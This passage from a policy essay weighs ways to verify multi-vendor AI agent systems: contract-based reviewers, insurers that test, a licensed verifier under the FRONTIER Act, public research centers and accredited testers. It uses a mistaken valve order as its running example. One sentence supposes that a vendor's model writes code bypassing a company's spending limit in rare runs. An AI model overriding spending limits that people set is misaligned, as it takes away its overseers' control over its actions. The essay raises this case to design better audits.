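The objection comes from the military's experience with Link 16, where two systems could follow the same standard and still treat a message differently. Language models make this more likely, because much of what they exchange is ordinary text. A stricter standard could help with known problems. If it required every quantity to include a unit and a pack size, the agents in the purchasing example would have had to find out whether the order form counted valves or boxes. But someone would have to think of that rule first, and an agent could still put the wrong pack size in a valid message. Standards bodies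 also have no power over a system whose owner does not want a certificate.

### A reviewer with access written into contracts

The integrator can hire its own reviewer now, without waiting for legislation. The reviewer could see the prompts, the connecting software and the logs, which are where many integration defects would show up. Its access to the vendors' models would depend on what the integrator had negotiated. Useful contract terms would include:

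- the right to share the vendor's test results, logs and technical answers with a named reviewer, who may not work for a competing vendor
- notice of every model update, with the old version available until the reviewer has finished
- a deadline for answering the reviewer's questions after a failure
- a duty to keep relevant records for a fixed period
- limits on redaction, and the reviewer's right to disclose what kind of information is missing

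The contract wording would have to be specific, because vague contracts have kept NASA from seeing some checkers' findings. But most customers are too small to get such terms from a large AI company. They could negotiate as a group, or wait for a bigger customer to get the terms first. Brundage and colleagues recommend that governments require audits when they buy AI services, especially for health and defense. Once a vendor has set up a secure process for one government, offering it to other customers should cost less, although the vendor might still see no reason to offer it.

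The reviewer would also depend on the client that designed the system, as QinetiQ did on the Nimrod. A customer who hires the reviewer directly, instead of leaving that to the integrator, gets closer to the classical form of independent verification. This is impossible in the purchasing example because the irrigation company is both the customer and the integrator.

### Insurers that demand testing

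Insurers have financial reasons to prevent failures. Hartford Steam Boiler, founded in 1866, inspected the boilers it insured, and supporters hope insurers will also inspect the AI systems they insure. The AI Underwriting Company, a startup that also helps fund AVERI, combines insurance for AI agents with its own standard and regular testing.

An insurer that covers a multi-vendor system loses money when the system fails, whichever part was responsible, so it has reason to check how the models interact as well as how each one performs. It may also insure thousands of companies that use the same vendors, which could give it more influence over those vendors than any one company would have.

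But insurers can also protect themselves by excluding AI from their policies. Some have asked for permission to do so, and Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly. Insurers that do cover AI have few past losses to base prices on. The risk is also difficult to insure because a faulty update to one popular model could produce claims from thousands of customers at once. An insurer would test for the losses it has to pay, which may leave out harm to people who can't successfully sue its customer.

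### The valve order under three proposals

In the purchasing example, the irrigation company asked for 5,000 valves and its agents ordered 5,000 boxes of 50. A verifier licensed under the FRONTIER Act would almost certainly not have prevented this. It would review how each vendor managed catastrophic risk, and a mistaken order is not one of the incidents the bill covers. Each of the 245,000 surplus valves would also have to cost more than $4,000 for the loss to reach $1 billion.

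A public research center could have run all three models together, but only if it had selected this company's system to check. If the center had 20 teams and each system took six weeks, it could check about 170 systems a year, while vendors kept updating their models. It would be more efficient to test one typical purchasing system on behalf of every company that had one. However, that test might miss the problem, because it arose partly from this company's own prompt.

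A reviewer hired by the company, perhaps because an insurer insisted, would have had the best chance of finding the fault. It could have read that prompt and placed trial orders with suppliers that sell valves singly, in boxes and by weight. But if the fault had instead been that vendor C's model wrote code bypassing the company's spending limit once in 10,000 runs, trial orders would probably have missed it. The reviewer would have needed vendor C's own test results, which vendor C could have refused to supply. The licensed verifier and the research center would both have been better placed to obtain them.

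### Combining the proposals

Because these checkers have different weaknesses, a combination could work better than any one of them. In the most developed combination, a public body accredits private testers. Brundage and colleagues recommend a non-profit "auditor of auditors" that could withdraw accreditation, modeled on the board that oversees the auditors of US public companies. The FRONTIER Act would give the Commerce Department a similar role.

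Neither goes far enough for agent systems with several vendors. Lawmakers would have to let accredited testers examine an assembled system at the integrator's or customer's request, and require each vendor to give the testers the information they reasonably need. They could limit these rules to systems that could cause serious harm, so that vendors would not have to answer questions about every purchasing tool. They could also prohibit the launch of such high-risk systems until the tester has reported.

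The public body could also charge developers and large integrators a fee, then assign and pay the testers, so that no tester would depend on pleasing the company it examined. The FRONTIER Act includes fees for large developers, but only to cover the cost of registering them. Companies would object to losing control over who enters their systems, and a slow public body could delay launches. The body could reduce both problems by letting a company reject a tester with a conflict of interest and by setting deadlines for reports.

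A research center could keep the main vendors' current models connected for testing, much as the Navy's Distributed Engineering Plant connected real combat systems. Private testers would find this the hardest technical part to build themselves. An accredited tester would bring the integrator's prompts and software, run trials on different combinations of models, and receive the results without seeing any vendor's secrets. The center could use the vendors' ordinary online services for most of this, so it would not have to store model weights that someone might steal. Vendors would still have to tell the center when their models changed, and the trials would be only as realistic as the orders, documents and suppliers the tester included.
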